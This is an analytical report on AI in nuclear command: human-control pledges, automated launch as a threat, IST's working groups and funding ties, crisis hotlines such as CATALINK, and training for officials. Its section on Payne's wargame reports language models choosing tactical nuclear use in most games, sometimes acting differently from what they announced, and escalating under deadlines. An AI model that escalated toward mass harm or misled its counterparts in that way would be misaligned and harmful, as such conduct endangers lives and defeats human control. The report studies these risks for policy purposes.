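Reiner called the slow procurement and the operators' distrust "disconnects", but both can also protect against accidents. In December he complained that testing standards were lagging too, and slow procurement at least gives testers time to catch up. But the operators' caution covers only the systems they choose themselves, and many nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, where the Pentagon is adopting AI much faster. The Arms Control Association warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the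 Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that badly configured software meant mainly for conventional operations could cause an accidental nuclear launch if conventional and nuclear systems are integrated.

### What a human in the loop commits the United States to

Human control is central to both the workshop's first takeaway and American policy. In its 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The second promise repeats the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost word for word.

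Two other official texts differ slightly. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That covers carrying out an order but not the information behind it. In its May 2026 report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" such decisions. This wording covers information again but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and the change may only be editorial. But read literally, the older wording requires a person at each critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer one.

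In 2012 the Pentagon defined a weapon as having a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop the weapon. The definition suits a drone or a missile battery but fits early warning poorly, because nobody selects a target when a satellite reports a launch. The government therefore has no public test for whether it is complying with the part of the promise that covers informing decisions.

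Software can shape a decision before a person makes it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that AI could change how early-warning systems process, verify and present an alert. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders may also receive menus of options that an algorithm has drawn up. A president who picks from such a menu is still in the loop, but he may never consider waiting for more evidence if the software left that option out.

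Critics want governments to say what human control requires in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". The Federation of American Scientists lists options that suggest what these might contain. One is a testing regime for nuclear software that measures both whether the machine works and how well the person and the machine perform together. Such a test could require an officer to catch a certain share of planted errors in a realistic drill, under the time limits of a real warning, so that an officer who stayed in the loop but approved everything the software proposed would fail.

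Williams argues that human control is not a sufficient standard. She writes that its meaning is unclear if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time they have so much that they need it to keep up. She proposes fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of a country's nuclear systems for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers have traditionally assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she thinks AI may make both assumptions wrong.

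The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* notes that each state can carry out its own review without negotiating with anyone. This avoids most of the obstacles to a treaty. But a rival may learn nothing from the result, since a government is unlikely to publish a list of faults in its nuclear forces. A periodic review could also fall behind software that its makers update every few weeks.

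### Why a state might give up human control

All of these proposals assume that governments want to keep control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe a reason they might give it up. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A computer won't hold back for that reason unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine can therefore make the threat more believable, as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

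They tested the idea with a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops there. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would launch automatically, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Among 800 members of the British public, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's red line rose from 11 to 20 per cent.

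A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant. In a third survey, 117 members of Parliament read both versions. Automation cut their support for crossing the line by about nine points, although they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought an automated threat would make retreat easier to explain to voters.

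*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same two writers, calls the effects meaningful but modest and urges NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch themselves. It also concedes that a real government would have a reason to bluff about such a system and that its rivals could not easily check its claims. The survey respondents did not face that doubt, so the results probably overstate what an automated threat would achieve.

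The finding still poses a problem for IST's two stable worlds. Their designers worry about states that automate in secret, and the usual remedy is better verification. But a state that wants to frighten its rivals would announce the automation, and inspectors who confirmed it would only strengthen the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest threatening sanctions against any state that builds such a system and formally banning automated launch, though they doubt anyone could verify compliance with a ban.

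### Whether the fear is misplaced

Peter W. Singer, who writes on war and technology, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong danger. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) begins with a widely reported simulation from King's College London in which, he says, language models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both players forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. That figure is a share of games, not decisions, and some games lasted up to 40 turns. Full strategic nuclear war broke out three times, twice because the simulation's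 random accidents made a model's chosen action more severe. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline and won none of them, but it escalated much further in games with one and won three-quarters of them.

In Payne's experiment, models act as leaders in a game with a winner. The game has no human commander or warning system, so the experiment cannot show how officials would use a model's advice or how often AI would raise a false alarm. Payne himself writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions."

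Singer agrees, and argues that governments are unlikely to hand nuclear decisions to AI. He says leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are even less inclined to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI to find and strike thousands of moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. He thinks AI raises the risk of war in other ways, by fuelling an arms race, spreading deception and misjudgement, and guiding weapons that leave leaders less time to decide.

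Singer's argument that leaders will keep control of the launch decision is persuasive for normal times, but the Soviet Union's Perimetr system is a partial counterexample. If Perimetr detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker. A person still had to act, but Soviet leaders had accepted that a machine would determine whether they were dead. Leaders who fear a surprise attack may give up more control than Singer expects.

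Singer is less convincing about influence, because AI can affect a decision without anyone consciously deferring to it. In his own example, hypersonic gliders manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them late and, he estimates, have less than ten minutes to decide. He concludes that governments should regulate those weapons first. Until they do, officers with only a few minutes will have less chance to question the software's output.

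## The expert initiative and unofficial dialogues of 2025 and 2026

On 11 December 2025, IST announced a second phase of its project on AI in nuclear command, again funded by Longview Philanthropy. Experts would turn the problems raised at the April workshop into recommendations for governments and companies.

### Four working groups and their audience

Four working groups do the research, and an executive committee of eight guides them. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) lists the members, and IST published short biographies of the chairs the same day.

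| Working group | Chair | Members listed |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive AI dynamics | Ankit Panda, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 12 |
| Global perspectives | Rebecca Hersman, Center for the Governance of AI | 20 |
| Technical development and trajectories | Ramsay Brown, a computational neuroscientist | 18 |
| Norms and governance | William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, and Brooke Taylor, a national security specialist | 16 |

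All four groups are to develop policy recommendations, and each group's work is meant to inform the others'. IST has not announced a separate product for each group. In December 2025 it said the intended readers were the Pentagon, STRATCOM and other military commands, the National Security Council, the governments of nuclear-armed states and companies that build AI. Its June 2026 list has the same American bodies and the leading AI labs, but no foreign governments. The omission may not be significant, since IST still says the recommendations are for "governments". It would matter if only the US government received them, because one of IST's main worries is that rival states will adopt AI unevenly.

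The executive committee held its first meeting online on 13 November 2025, four weeks before IST announced that it would create the committee. It met again for a full day in San Francisco on 2 April 2026, and 83 people attended a plenary session in Washington on 11 May. IST wrote on 1 June that it had held half of its planned meetings and would deliver final recommendations to senior decision-makers by late 2026. A search on 6 December 2026 found neither the recommendations nor any working-group papers, though IST may have briefed officials privately.

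IST's nuclear team discussed "emerging findings" with military officers and other practitioners at STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in the summer, according to *IST at STRATCOM*, a September post by IST staff member Cortino.

Philip Reiner's public remarks on competition among nuclear-armed states are fairly general. In October 2025 he interviewed Panda in Palo Alto about Panda's book on the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. They stressed the need to find political and technical solutions together, according to IST's *The New Nuclear Age* (2025). In December Reiner warned that the lag in rules and testing would have "cascading effects on global strategic stability", but he did not say which effects he expected first.

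### Access and independence

Several committee members have worked inside the system they are advising on. Robert Kehler and Jack Shanahan are retired Air Force generals. Kehler led STRATCOM, and Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Todd Sriver is the acting executive director of the Pentagon's Nuclear Integration and Portfolio Management office. Geoff Schaefer is a vice president at Leidos, a defence contractor. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. The other three are Hersman, Colin Kahl of Stanford and Austin Long of MIT.

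IST chose this mix because it wants policymakers, scholars, defence practitioners and engineers in one structured dialogue, and recommendations that are "practical and actionable". The case for including insiders is strong in this field because IST's earlier work relied almost entirely on open sources, and a former commander can tell a working group that an idea would fail in the real system, even if he cannot explain why. Committee members are also expected to be the main contacts with senior officials and to help arrange briefings.

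However, the same committee approves the research priorities and methods at the start and tests the conclusions at the end, so its criticism is useful but is not independent review. If a working group proposed keeping AI out of attack assessment altogether, the proposal would go for comment to an official with a role in nuclear programmes and an executive whose company works for the military. IST has not said whether the committee can block a recommendation.

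IST's framing also leans towards adoption. The institute sees the danger in integration "done incorrectly" and wants to reduce the risks while "maximizing beneficial applications". A group could still conclude that some uses are never worth the risk, and some members might argue for that. Besides Bourgon, the norms group includes Michael Klare, who has written critically about military AI for the Arms Control Association. The technical group includes "Pliny the Elder", apparently the pseudonymous hacker known for breaking chatbots' safeguards.

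The funder's role is harder to defend. Longview has paid for the project since November 2024, when IST announced the partnership in *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024). Matthew Gentzel, whom IST thanked for his support in the December announcement, belongs to the group on competitive dynamics. He investigates grants for Longview and co-manages its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, according to Longview's profile, *Matthew Gentzel*. Longview's staff list also includes Max Hoell and Shane Ward, and the same names appear in the groups on global perspectives and on norms. If these are the same people, the funder has staff in three of the four groups.

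Gentzel's group may have a link to a second IST funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, which pays for IST's training programme. The group includes a James McKeon, and a man of that name was a program officer at the corporation in April 2025, when he spoke to Axios for *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The corporation is a foundation separate from the think tank where Panda works.

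No public evidence suggests that a funder has influenced a finding. The more ordinary risk is that an expert who hopes for a grant will hesitate to tell the person who assesses grants that the project rests on a mistake. Gentzel has relevant experience, including work for OpenAI and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so IST could have wanted him for his knowledge alone. But IST lists working-group members without their employers, so readers have to discover the connection themselves. Publishing the affiliations and any dissents would remove much of the problem.

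### How much of this is Track II diplomacy

In the December announcement, IST also said it hoped to encourage "dialogues across the nuclear-armed states". Track II talks are between non-officials from different countries, while Track 1.5 talks also include officials. Governments use both to try out ideas without committing themselves.

The closest event to an unofficial dialogue in IST's record took place in London on 3 and 4 May 2023, and the German and Swiss foreign ministries sponsored it. Wehsener and Mishra (2023) report in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* that participants came from the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, India, Pakistan, China and Russia, and from NATO and other organisations. IST calls the event a workshop, but it resembles a Track 1.5 dialogue because policymakers and diplomats attended alongside scholars and engineers.

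The London meeting was about how leaders communicate in a crisis, and AI was discussed as one of several threats to those communications. Participants agreed that existing channels were inadequate. They noted that diplomats sometimes conduct back-channel talks over WhatsApp or Signal, usually on personal phones. An attacker who controls the phone can read such messages despite the encryption, and the mobile network may fail just before a nuclear launch. The published summary does not attribute any statement to a country, so readers cannot tell whether the Chinese and Russian participants shared the Americans' concerns.

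IST's later meetings are less clearly dialogues between rivals. In July 2024 IST held an online discussion with people who had written papers on improving hotlines for India, Pakistan, Russia and Britain. That September it ran a side event on AI and nuclear weapons at an international summit on military AI in Seoul. In November 2024 it held a technical workshop in Washington. Participants advised IST to work with engineers from other countries, including Russia and China, according to Steins in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*. The advice suggests that IST was not yet working with enough foreign engineers. A February 2026 workshop in Geneva brought together diplomats, policy experts and technologists, but IST has not published their nationalities.

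The global perspectives group has well-known specialists on other nuclear powers, including Tong Zhao on China, Manpreet Sethi on India and Feroz Khan on Pakistan. IST gives no affiliations for them and does not present them as national teams. They take part as individuals in an American project with mainly American readers, and they can correct Washington's assumptions about how another military thinks. In a dialogue between national groups, each side can also take a proposal to its own officials and return with their response.

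Other organisations have come closer to that model. From 2022 to 2024 the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy brought together specialists from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to discuss AI in nuclear command. They held four in-person roundtables and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). In *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia* (2026), the British think tank BASIC describes two dialogues it ran with Indian and Pakistani participants, each apparently built around a crisis simulation. The public record appears to contain nothing comparable from IST on AI in nuclear command.

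### CATALINK, a hotline for the worst case

Much of IST's international work promotes CATALINK, a proposed system for leaders of nuclear-armed states to exchange messages before, during or even after a nuclear war. It grew out of a 2019 workshop at Stanford, but IST has given two accounts of which one. *About CATALINK* says it was held at the Hoover Institution, while *Last Chance* credits an October meeting at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The October meeting is more likely, because the report that proposed the system came out of it.

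Washington and Moscow opened the first nuclear hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teletype link and has carried email since 2008. Other pairs of states followed, but some nuclear-armed states still have no direct line to each other, and no hotline connects more than two of them. IST points out in *CATALINK* that communications links are among the first targets in a war, so existing lines could fail when leaders most need them.

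IST's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a system in three parts. A simple device called the Puck sends text messages. The Broker chooses a route for them, switching between satellites, fibre-optic cables, commercial networks and radio. If those fail, it falls back on ROCCS, a permanent mesh network in which many stations relay each other's traffic, so messages can bypass any that an attack has destroyed.

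Before two leaders can use the system, their representatives have to meet and exchange encryption keys by hand, so that only the chosen recipients can read a message. *About CATALINK* leaves each state to decide whether a president, a prime minister or someone authorised to negotiate holds the device. Each state would build its own Puck and Broker with parts from suppliers it trusts. The prototype code is public, and the former Google security executive Eric Grosse wrote much of it. IST plans to limit design errors with mathematical proofs and to invite outsiders to attack the system.

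This design deals well with the fear that a rival has hidden something in the equipment, but only if a state builds that equipment itself. The states would have to own and maintain the mesh network jointly. Encryption would stop a hostile operator from reading a message but not from refusing to pass it on, so the network would need enough stations controlled by different governments. A secret could also be exposed if the recipient's device is compromised, and the sender cannot inspect that device.

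The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and each pair that wanted a private channel would have to meet before a crisis to exchange keys. This is politically difficult because the governments that most need a new line may be the least willing to arrange that meeting.

CATALINK is still a design. In 2020 the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* named building a prototype as the next step. Supporters later wrote in a *Foreign Policy* op-ed, in a passage reproduced by the European Leadership Network, that the project had "gone beyond the conceptual stage" and was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. IST's project site calls CATALINK a "blueprint", and the 2026 brief still lists further technical development first among its next steps. IST names no nuclear-armed state that has agreed to adopt it. The published endorsements from government officials come from Switzerland and Germany,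 which fund the work.

### Whether leaders would answer, or believe the reply

A working hotline can still fail to prevent a clash. In *Securing the Signal*, IST's study of the problem, Steins (2025) gives the example of the line that American and Russian forces used in Syria to avoid accidental fights. By his account, Russia began using it for ambiguous threats, and both sides came to doubt what they heard. Russia then warned American forces to leave a position before an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying, but Russia misread their intentions and attacked, and the fighting caused dozens of Russian casualties.

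China, which refused the American call after the balloon incident, has argued that better crisis communication should wait until broader security conditions improve. A new device would not change that position, and even the most resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates to respond. According to IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that hotlines depend on trust and on people who already have authority to speak.

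A more reliable line would at least make silence easier to interpret. At present, an unanswered message may mean a cut cable or a deliberate refusal. If both governments know the line works, the caller can rule out a cut cable. But that could make things worse, because a leader who is only waiting for advice may then look hostile.

Cryptography solves only one of the two problems involved in trust. Keys exchanged in person would make it very hard for an outsider to pose as a president. A Russian prankster posing as the UN secretary-general once fooled Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, on the phone. IST counts this call as a deepfake, though a good mimic would not need AI. Steins also suggests fingerprint or iris scans, but if a leader dies in a war, the successor may not be enrolled.

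An authentic message can still be a lie, which is a harder problem. Suppose a country's software reports a launch and its president asks the rival whether it has attacked. An innocent government would say no, but so would an attacker trying to gain time. The denial is informative only if it comes with something the president can check, such as the location of a fire that a satellite has mistaken for a rocket, or an order recalling bombers. Steins similarly suggests that states link messages to actions others can verify. He also wants them to practise regularly and agree to answer at any hour.

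CATALINK is also limited by its speed. IST expects the Puck to deliver a text "in minutes". Leaders might be able to exchange a question and an answer while an intercontinental missile is in flight, but probably not if the missile came from a nearby submarine. CATALINK is better suited to the hours before a launch, or to stopping a war that has already begun.

The exercise in Geneva on 18 February 2026 did not settle these doubts. Participants played four fictional nuclear powers whose internet and military links failed after damage to undersea cables. They increasingly could not tell deception from technical failure. Some turned to social media and public speeches, but other players had trouble believing them. Intermediaries could confirm a message but took too long. IST's preliminary conclusion is that a lack of trusted channels could speed up escalation. But the scenario removed the channels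 at the start, so it was bound to make a resilient one look valuable. A better test would give some groups a working hotline and see whether they answered it. IST has kept working on the subject, and in November it published Murphy's recommendations on hotlines in *Lost Signals*.

### Training officials and a permanent home

The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which IST opened to applicants in February 2026, teaches mid-career nuclear specialists how AI tools work. It could reduce the kind of confusion over terms that arose in IST's 2023 exercise. The first cohort has 26 members from six countries, chosen from more than 100 applicants, according to IST's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes the week they spent in the Bay Area. The programme also includes policy workshops.

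Carnegie Corporation made a two-year grant for 25 to 30 people a year. According to its grant record, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, it did so because most nuclear experts in civil society and academia lack the technical knowledge to assess AI. But only four members of the first cohort come from universities, non-profits or philanthropy, including Longview's Hoell. Fourteen work for the US government or armed forces, and six more work at nuclear weapons sites or a federally funded research institute.

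This gives IST contacts in the offices that will buy and use the software. One member works at the State Department centre that runs communication lines with other governments, and four work for the Joint Staff. It is unclear whether the training improves their judgement, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much. IST could test this by giving each cohort the same task, with a partly unreliable AI adviser, before and after the course.

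In September 2026 IST put the AI project, CATALINK and the Accelerator under a new Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability. According to IST's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies*, the centre will do applied research and develop policy to make technology "a force for stability".
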